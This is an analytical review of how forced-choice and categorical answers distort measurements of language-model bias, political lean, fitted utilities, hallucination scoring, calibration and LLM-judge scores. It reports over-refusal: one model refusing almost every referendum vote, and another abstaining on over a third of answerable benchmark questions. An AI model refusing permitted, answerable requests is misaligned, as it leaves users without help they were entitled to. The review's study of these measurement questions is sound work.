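Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, seem to have found the opposite in tests of social bias. They asked ten open-weight models to choose between two people, groups or statements, and then added the option "Prefer not to answer". They report that adding this option rarely shifted the results by more than five percentage points. They measured the parity gap, which is the absolute difference between the percentages of choices for each side. The table shows their results on gender for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column is an estimate that counts each neutral answer as zero.

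| Test | Gap, forced choice | Neutral answers, when allowed | Gap among the other answers | Gap over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: which statement is more unusual | 61.0 | 2.2% | 60.8 | 59 |
| RedditBias: same task, other statements | 74.6 | 19.9% | 80.4 | 64 |
| BBQ: questions the text doesn't answer | 26.0 | 92.6% | 14.4 | 1 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get a benefit | 77.4 | 91.9% | 32.6 | 3 |
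| DecodingTrust: who is likelier to make a toxic remark | 95.2 | 24.4% | 96.6 | 73 |

Most of the disagreement arises because the two teams counted different things. Mahajan and colleagues report how often models stay neutral, while Marcuzzi and colleagues report the lean among the non-neutral answers. In the 60-item quiz, that lean is 55% to 45% with or without a neutral option, even though "it depends" gets 80% of the probability when it is offered.

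Whether a model has reason to decline also depends on the question. A model can judge which of two statements is more unusual without preferring either, so it has little reason to decline. On BBQ, the text doesn't contain the answer, so declining is correct.

"Rarely" is also too strong for some of these results. When models compared two options in the gender tests, the neutral option changed the gap by at least five points in 23 of the 50 model-test combinations, including nine of the ten on BBQ.

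Marcuzzi and colleagues warn against treating a high rate of neutral answers as proof of fairness, because developers may have trained the model to decline sensitive questions. The test they prefer can also mislead. Asking "Mary or James?" produced much larger gaps than asking about each person separately. If a model has to pick one and always picks the candidate it rates higher, a two-point difference in ratings becomes a 100-point gap in how often it picks each candidate.

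### Habits of answering yes, no or A

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for it with classification questions about legal texts. In English, changing a question such as "Is this clause valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" raised the number of answers that rejected the first option by 31% to 203%. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concluded that, in English, models lean towards answering "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

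Braun's counts for another pair of questions point more to a tendency to reject whatever the question suggests than to a habit of saying "no". A respondent with a settled view should say "yes" to only one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and so to half of all such questions. Four of the models said "yes" 60% to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. In every model, each wording produced more rejections of the statement than the original two-option question did. However, the word "disagree" may simply have confused the models.

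A model's habit of favouring one answer is easier to measure on questions with known answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models to judge short inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct minus accuracy where "no" was correct. It ranged from −0.66 to +0.84 across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly towards "yes" (+0.10), while Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and GPT-5.4-mini (−0.34) leaned towards "no". Qwen3 0.6B, which had the strongest "yes" bias, said "yes" to almost everything, but its overall accuracy of 54.8% hides this.

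The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and used a temperature of zero, which exaggerates slight preferences. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When they replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Questions such as "Is it not correct that...?" are ambiguous in English, so a political questionnaire that contains them may measure how a model interprets negatives.

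Models also favor particular letters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an older model, LLaMA-30B, chose A on 34.6% of four-option questions and D on 15.8%, although the correct answers were evenly spread. The usual remedy is to ask each question again with the options in a different order. This balances out the letters, but a model that picks "A" both times appears to be evenly split between the two options. Researchers should therefore also report how often the answer changes with the order.

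### Left-wing on a questionnaire, centrist in referenda

A different questionnaire can give a different political result even when the number of sides on offer stays the same. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) first gave models Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates they agree with. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. All the models fell in a narrow area to the left of the parliament's average.

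Barmettler then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight models. On Smartvote, these eight agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist Die Mitte, but on the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its position on the referenda.

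The lack of a neutral option can't explain the difference, because neither test had one. Smartvote offered "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", while the referenda offered only "yes" and "no". Barmettler argues that reducing four answer options to two can lower overall agreement but can't change which party a model is closest to.

Reducing graded answers to yes or no can, in principle, change which party a model appears closest to. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" (75) to one question and "rather no" (25) to another. Party A answers "yes" (100) to both, while party B answers "rather no" (25) and then "rather yes" (75). Barmettler's agreement score for Smartvote, which is 100 minus a penalty based on the squared differences, puts the model closer to party B (75) than to party A (69). If we keep only yes or no, the model is closer to party A, agreeing with it on one question and with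 party B on neither. Whether such a reversal happened in the Swiss data depends on the actual answers, and Barmettler concedes that the study can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behavior.

The content of the questions also changed, and Barmettler suggests that models favor progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. However, one Smartvote question is also specific, proposing a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The models were also compared with parties' official recommendations instead of politicians' own answers. Some models may have remembered the referendum results, since GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 97.9% of the referenda.

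Grok 4.20 voted "no" on 94% of the referenda and Mistral Large on 83%. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler describes them as averse to change, not right-wing. But Barmettler used a temperature of zero, so a slight preference for "no" on each proposal could produce the same totals as firm opposition. Mistral also voted "yes" on 17% of the proposals in German but on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, where it refused 42% of the time. An answering habit that varies by language could explain Mistral's votes at least as well as a dislike of change.

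### Is the left-wing lean an effect of the format?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) suggests that earlier studies may have measured the answers a model defaults to when forced to choose, which happen to match progressive positions on the quizzes those studies used. Tam gave 84 sentence openings, most of them political, to Llama 3.1 8B. One was "Abortion access in America should be...". Before alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants, the model often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. After the training, it gave a balanced overview of political topics, which it can't do on a quiz that demands "agree" or "disagree".

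This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one small model, and Tam contrasts that model's open-ended replies with other researchers' quiz results. Balanced writing also doesn't prove that a model has no lean. Tam found that the model's activations still contained a direction that separated Republican from Democratic text, and that the structure needed to steer its output along that direction survived the training. The Swiss referenda also weigh against the explanation, because they forced a choice and produced no left-wing lean.

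A consistent lean under forced choice is still informative. If the format produced arbitrary answers, we would expect some models to land on the left and others on the right, but all 66 landed on the left of the Swiss parliament. The result also predicts how models will answer when a user demands a single word. It doesn't show how strong the lean is, or whether a model would express it unprompted.

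Some models keep their lean even when told to answer at random. When Marcuzzi and colleagues gave models this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B's parity gap on StereoSet fell only from 61.0 to 58.8, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 65.2 to 2.8. Models with similar forced-choice scores can therefore behave very differently when told to answer at random.

Forced choices may be more reliable for comparing models than for describing a single model. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two reasonable actions that reflected different cultural values. Changing the topic, role, language or temperature sometimes moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order. Every version forced a choice, so the order might change if models could stay neutral.

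Open-ended questions remove the forced choice but don't reveal a fixed opinion, because a model's answer still depends on how the question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contested political topics using the vocabulary of one side or the other, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing only the vocabulary reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a particularly strong effect on free-text answers.

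When two tests disagree, they may be measuring different things. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, give the example of models that pair male names with jobs such as surgeon, but give the same ratings to equally good résumés from men and women. Both results can be true. Morehouse and colleagues recommend choosing the test closest to the use in question, and treating a conflict between tests as a clue to when a bias appears.

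To find out how much of the Swiss difference comes from the format, a researcher would have to keep the content fixed. They could give the same models the same 48 proposals with yes-or-no answers, with a four-point scale, with a neutral option, and with a request for a probability.

### Moral choices as probabilities

An early survey of models' moral beliefs, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), gave 28 models 687 scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one. Each scenario offered two actions, such as helping a terminally ill parent to die or refusing. The researchers phrased each question in three ways and put the actions in both orders, making six versions. They sampled five or ten answers to each version at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results into a probability for each action, rather than recording only the top answer.

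Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But several of the most advanced models of the time, including GPT-4, usually had a clear preference even in ambiguous cases, splitting their answers about 80/20 on average.

Scherrer and colleagues also used the six versions to help separate uncertainty from sensitivity to wording. They measured how much the distributions differed between versions, which the average alone would not show. Some of the smallest models were confident on each wording but inconsistent across wordings.

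The survey still had no neutral option. Its prompts told models not to say they couldn't answer moral questions, and the researchers excluded invalid answers. If a model gave no valid answer to one version of a question, they recorded its probability as 0.5. A model that always declined would look the same as one that split evenly between the options. Didenko and colleagues also criticize this collection of scenarios and three similar ones for being only in English and for not showing whether models keep the same order when the test conditions change.

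### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The best-known claims about models' values come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually sampled ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 1, presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

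They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values an outcome, to those frequencies. In their model, each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If both standard deviations are 1, a difference of 0.46 between the means implies that the model chooses x 63% of the time, and a difference of 2.9 implies 98%. The method therefore preserves the strength of a preference, which argmax would discard.

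Some of the paper's conclusions depend on the forced choice much more than others:

- **Completeness.** Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and more consistently across framings. They took this as a sign of complete preferences, meaning that a model can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. This claim depends heavily on the format, because a model couldn't reply that two outcomes were equal or not comparable. The neutral answers in "Mind the Gap" suggest that many models would have used such an option, although that test compared abstract values.
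- **Transitivity.** If a model prefers x to y and y to z, it should prefer x to z. The largest models broke this rule in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three. Someone answering by coin flips would do so 25% of the time, so forced choice alone can't explain the result. It shows that the answers follow an order, but not that the preferences are strong.
- **Fit.** The researchers tested whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices, but reduced the choice frequencies to a single winner first. A correct prediction therefore counts the same whether the model chose that outcome 55% or 95% of the time.
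- **Political values.** Fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals placed most models close together, in line with earlier reports of a left-wing lean. The models' relative positions use graded information, but every answer still had to favor one of two policies.

The paper's most striking claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers never recorded the model stating such a rate. They fitted a curve to its choices between different numbers of lives, U = a ln(N) + b, and found the numbers at which two countries had equal utility. If both countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

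exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

A small slope means that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, so even a modest preference between countries can produce a large exchange rate. With a slope of 0.2, for example, a difference in b of 0.46 gives an exchange rate of ten to one. If the standard deviations are 1, a model with that difference chooses the preferred country only 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

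Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the temperature left the fitted means for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini almost perfectly correlated (above 0.99). The rankings were also stable when they changed the language, the wording or the option labels. None of these variations offered a neutral answer. In a separate test with free-text answers, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B", though the example question, which painting the model would save from a fire, also asked for a single choice.

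Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model performs tasks. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without being told the promised outcome.

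When a model was promised an outcome it ranked highly, its entries won 51.2% of comparisons with entries written for an outcome it ranked low, no better than chance. A plain instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models had room to improve. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5% against entries with no promised outcome, so the models responded to some consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. Their test covers only the quality of writing, and a preference might still matter when a model has to choose between two actions.

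Exchange rates also depend on the distances between utilities, not just their order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such distances in models' estimates of what a person would pay. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that $20 would compensate them for getting the second item instead of the first. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. Those answers concerned a user's preferences, so they don't refute the claims about models' own values, but they are a reason to ask models for such amounts directly before relying on an exchange rate inferred from choices between "A" and "B".

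## Accuracy, calibration and judge scores on benchmarks

Unlike questions about a model's political views, benchmark questions have correct answers, so researchers can check both a model's answers and its confidence against them. But categorical answers can still make a calibrated model look overconfident, and the usual scoring rewards models for answering without expressing uncertainty.

### How firm answers create apparent overconfidence

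A model with a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 answers is calibrated if 70 of them are right. But if it writes only "B" or "1912", a reader who takes every answer as a firm assertion will count 30 confident mistakes. Treating the answers as certain gives an ECE of 0.30, as in the earlier ten-question example. An ECE calculated this way always equals the error rate, so it can't distinguish a model that was uncertain from one that was certain. It would also make a perfectly calibrated model look more overconfident on a hard test than on an easy one.

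Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that people and automated agents see only the generated text, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its stated probabilities, hedges and refusals. If the text has none of these, an answer with 70% confidence looks the same as one with 99%.

### Why any guess beats "don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "don't know" always scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

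Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this marking helps hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist. In one example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The first half of their argument explains where such errors come from. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it never saw in training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the birthdays in similar text are ones the model never saw. A model that imitates the text will write a date anyway. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model with only pre-training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

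They use the model's probabilities to classify statements as valid or false, on a test set with equal numbers of each. Their general theorem is that, roughly, the model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test.

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated in an unusual sense, which is that its probabilities for whole texts match how often those texts occur. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no false claims, but it would be badly calibrated in this sense because ordinary text rarely consists of that phrase. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model with accurate credences has to state falsehoods, since it can abstain.

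Kalai and colleagues also argue that later training hasn't removed the errors because developers choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, and those scores favor guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including the exam-style MMLU-Pro and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine give no credit for "don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, but a fair one with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so a guess may score better than an honest "don't know" there too.

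Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expanded their earlier work in a journal article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models only the questions, then added that only right answers would earn credit and that the models should guess if they were unsure.

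| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. The first ranking therefore reflected both what the models knew and how willing they were to guess.

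OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a version of GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of the SimpleQA questions. InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter who said nobody would use a system that replied "I don't know" more than half the time.

The table suggests that more guessing would mostly give those users more wrong answers. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, or nearly ten extra mistakes for each extra right answer. SimpleQA's questions also cover obscure facts, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, so a model that abstains on half of them won't necessarily abstain on half of what users ask.

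### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting points for mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its credence exceeds the target.

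With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, while one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this target as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%. The journal article has 3.)

The next table applies several targets to the model with a credence of 0.7 on every question.

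| Confidence target | Penalty for a mistake | Average score if it always answers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | "Don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | "Don't know" |

When the target rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the ideal number of "don't know" replies goes from 0 to 100, although the model's credences stay the same. The abstention rate at a single target is therefore a count at a cut-off and has all the problems described earlier. Using several targets narrows down the credence, as the nine decisions did in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

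A stated target also lets evaluators detect overconfidence from categorical answers alone. If a model follows the instructions and its credences are calibrated, more than 75% of the answers it gives at a target of 0.75 should be right, and its average score shouldn't fall below zero except by chance. In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from different companies at targets of 0.75 and 0.9. All four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything. The models' credences may have been too high, or the models may have failed to apply the target, and the scores don't show which.

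The proposal differs from older penalty schemes mainly in telling the model the penalty. Without that information, a model has to guess how many points a mistake loses, and either caution or boldness could be right depending on the use. The table shows how much this matters for the same four models. Scores are averages per question, with a penalty of 1 point per mistake.

| Model | Accuracy, question only | Score with unstated penalty | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with stated penalty |
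|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on plain accuracy but second when each wrong answer loses a point. It left about a third of the questions unanswered, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered nearly all of them. Telling the models to guess cuts Claude's gap to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4, so most of the original gap came from abstaining. When the prompt states the penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 improve more than Claude, and Claude is last again. Gemini 3 Pro leads under every rule. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalize costs, so the small differences among the other three are weak evidence of which model is better.

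They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice and then checked whether the two answers agreed, replying "I don't know" if they didn't. On plain questions, this raised every model's score with the penalty but lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With the marking stated in the prompt, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. (At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

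Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so questions without one are closer to normal use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and "don't know" also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

### Benchmarks that penalize guessing

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 give models some reason to abstain, but they differ in how heavily they penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which tests factual knowledge in areas that matter to industry and academia, ranks models by an index that scores a wrong guess below an abstention. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. This is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5, which Kalai and colleagues consider better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every use.

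*Know2Guess* (2026) includes both questions that a model should answer and questions on which it should abstain. The table shows results for four small open-weight models.

| Model | Accuracy where an answer is expected | Abstention where it should abstain | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 92% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44% | 94% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 34% | 100% | 0.47 |
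| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 11% | about 0.35 |

The two approximate figures assume that reliability is the share of all questions on which the model either answers correctly or correctly abstains. The published figures for the first two models fit this assumption, with about a fifth of the questions calling for abstention. Under this assumption, Llama-3-8B scores about seven points higher than Qwen3-8B on accuracy but about 12 points lower on reliability.

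Abstaining too often also lowers a model's score. Qwen3-8B abstained on 36% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6% for Qwen3.5-9B. If reliability works as assumed here, a wrong answer to an answerable question lowers the score no more than "don't know" does. Once a model recognizes a question as answerable, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore better than abstaining. The score depends more on telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones than on having accurate credences.

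AA-Omniscience and Know2Guess are new tests, but Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to change. They argue that a few specialized tests will have little influence while the best-known scores still reward guessing.

### When a low calibration error means little

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark report a calibration score beside its main result, which they consider compatible with changing the marking. But a single calibration figure can be as misleading as a single accuracy figure. The next table compares four imaginary models that each get 70 of 100 questions right. The second and third models each correctly answer 54 of the 60 questions on which they are more confident and 16 of the other 40. The last two columns assume that each model answers only when its confidence is above the target.

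| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Score, target 0.5 | Score, target 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.9 on 60, 0.4 on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 on 60, 0.6 on 40 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 on all 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The first model, described earlier, has a perfect ECE, but its constant confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The third model is overconfident throughout and has a much worse ECE, but it is more useful at a target of 0.75 because it picks out the 60 questions on which it is usually right. At a target of 0.5, it loses points because its overconfidence leads it to answer 40 questions that it mostly gets wrong.

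Calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe two extreme cases in which a model always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if it is always wrong and 100% if it is always right.

They make this point about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions whose published results include a calibration error for each model. In mid-2025, every published accuracy was below 30%, and most calibration errors were above 70%. Errors that large require high stated confidence on most questions. Because confidence is so uniformly high, the calibration error adds little information beyond the low accuracy.

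*A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026), a small project posted on an online forum, asked six models how many species belong to various groups of birds. On ECE alone, GPT-4o, one of the older models, looked best calibrated, because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated, so a wider range of values doesn't guarantee better calibration. With only 54 questions per model, the project can't separate the best models from one another, but it gives a concrete case of ECE producing a misleading ranking.

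The bird test also asked each model for a low, a middle and a high estimate, rather than a single answer with a single confidence. The true number should fall below these estimates 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, so about 80% of the true numbers should lie between the low and high estimates. DanRKAlex scored them with a version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities, which accounts for the spread of the estimates. On this measure Claude Opus 4.8 did best overall, and Sonnet 5 did best on groups where experts don't dispute the classification.

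The answers could be checked for consistency without an answer key, because a genus can't have more species than the family it belongs to. DanRKAlex asked about each group in a separate session, so no model had access to its earlier answers. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule, twice.

### Calibration of the top answer and of the whole distribution

ECE as benchmarks normally use it covers only a model's confidence in the answer it chose. A researcher who wants a total needs the probabilities of the other answers to be right as well. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 50 questions and "no" to another 50, always with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 45 of the "yes" answers and 35 of the "no" answers right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is zero. The two totals are

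average credence in "yes": 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%

questions where "yes" is correct: 45 + 15 = 60%

A model can thus have a perfect ECE while its average credence is ten points off. Here the model is underconfident when it says "yes" and overconfident when it says "no", and the two errors cancel out when ECE puts all the answers in one bin. To find them, the researcher has to group the questions by the probability of "yes" instead of by confidence in the chosen answer.

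With more than two options, the model's confidence in its top answer could also be calibrated while it divides the rest of the probability wrongly. Suppose it always gives 60% to A, 40% to B and 0% to C, while the correct answer is A on 60% of questions and C on the other 40%. Its confidence in A is perfectly calibrated, but its average credences in B and C are both off by 40 points.

Checking the whole distribution is practical for multiple-choice questions but much harder for open ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward for correctness and a Brier penalty, and mainly has the model give one answer and one confidence. It notes that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical when there are very many or when the model reasons first. Good calibration after such training is evidence about how far to trust the model's chosen answers, but not about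 its average credence in each possible answer.

### Mean scores and top scores from model judges

Many benchmarks have no answer key because they involve writing essays, summaries or advice. Researchers often use another language model to judge these texts, for example by giving each a score from 1 to 9. The judge assigns a probability to every score, but the software usually keeps only the most probable one.

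Suppose a judge gives one essay a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score for both is 7, so the software records a tie. Their mean scores, 7.4 and 6.6, show that the judge prefers the first.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readouts on pairs of replies where people had already chosen the better one. The mean agreed with the human choice more often in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, prompts and datasets. The table shows agreement on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench when the judge scored each reply separately. A tie counts as half right.

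| Judge | Reasoning first: top score | Reasoning first: mean | No reasoning: top score | No reasoning: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Where the study gives figures, most of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the reply that people preferred in 72% of those. These pairs contribute 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Rounding the mean to a whole number removed much of the gain, lowering agreement from 88.0% to 85.2% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 75.0% for Llama.

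On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's top scores still tied in 20% of pairs, and Llama's in 24%. The judges may have favored a few round numbers, as models do when they state their confidence.

When the judges wrote a short explanation before the score, the mean's advantage fell from 7.4 points to 2.3, averaged over the four judges. Reasoning made the scores more concentrated, which left less information for the mean to recover. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. The judges wrote a single chain of reasoning each time, so the experiment didn't test the effect of averaging over several chains.

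When judges had to pick the better of two replies instead of scoring them, the smaller models usually did better when they reasoned first. For Prometheus 2 7B, agreement using the mean was 69.7% with reasoning and 48.8% without it, which is about the level of guessing.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) later compared mean scores, which it calls soft scores, with top scores on a wider range of tasks, including summaries, dialogue and translation. The judges were small open-weight models, assessed by how closely their scores followed the order of human ratings. Soft scores did better in most, but not all, of the valid runs. The study also tested more scales. Each of the five, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

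They also built a system that combines the full distributions of six judges, weighting each judge separately for each text. Its average rank correlation with human ratings over ten test conditions was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. Both methods keep the full distributions, so the gain comes from the weighting. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, and given the margins of error, it may have done as well as the combined system. All three correlations are low, so a judge's scores can remain a poor guide to human opinion even with a better readout.

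Both studies measured agreement on individual texts or pairs. Many leaderboards instead report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's reply. This rate has the same discretization bias as any count of top answers. If a judge gives model A a 55% chance of having the better reply on every prompt, counting only the judge's top choices gives A a win rate of 100%.

If people have already rated some of the texts, a researcher can use those ratings to choose the scale and readout before scoring the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this on 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Overall, settings chosen on one set of rated texts did better on new texts than always using soft scores from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10.

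## When a categorical answer is the right measure, and how to correct a count

Categorical answers are the right measure for claims about what a system does, because users usually see a model's answers and not its probabilities. Suppose a bank's model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on each of 100 loan applications, and the bank's software follows the top answer. All 100 applicants get a loan and none of them encounters the 70%, so the system's approval rate is 100%.

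### A skew in what users saw

In 2018 Twitter began using a saliency algorithm to crop photos for previews. A model predicted how much people would look at each point on a grid over the photo, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point. In 2020 users complained that the crops favored light-skinned people over dark-skinned ones.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra tested the complaint. They placed two celebrity photos side by side, each from a different group (Black women, Black men, white women or white men), and recorded which photo contained the top point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. An unbiased system would choose each group half the time, but this one chose white women over Black men in 63.5% of trials. Twitter's post *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports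 overall differences from an even split of 8 points in favor of women over men and 4 points in favor of white people over Black people.

Yee and colleagues name argmax as one likely cause. The scores of different people in a group photo often differ only slightly, but the crop centers on a single point and is the same for every viewer. If a popular account shares the photo, a tiny difference in score decides which person a large audience sees. The highest score in a photo also tended to be higher for women than for men, but the median score showed no similar gap. A rule that uses only the maximum can therefore favor a group whose scores merely vary more.

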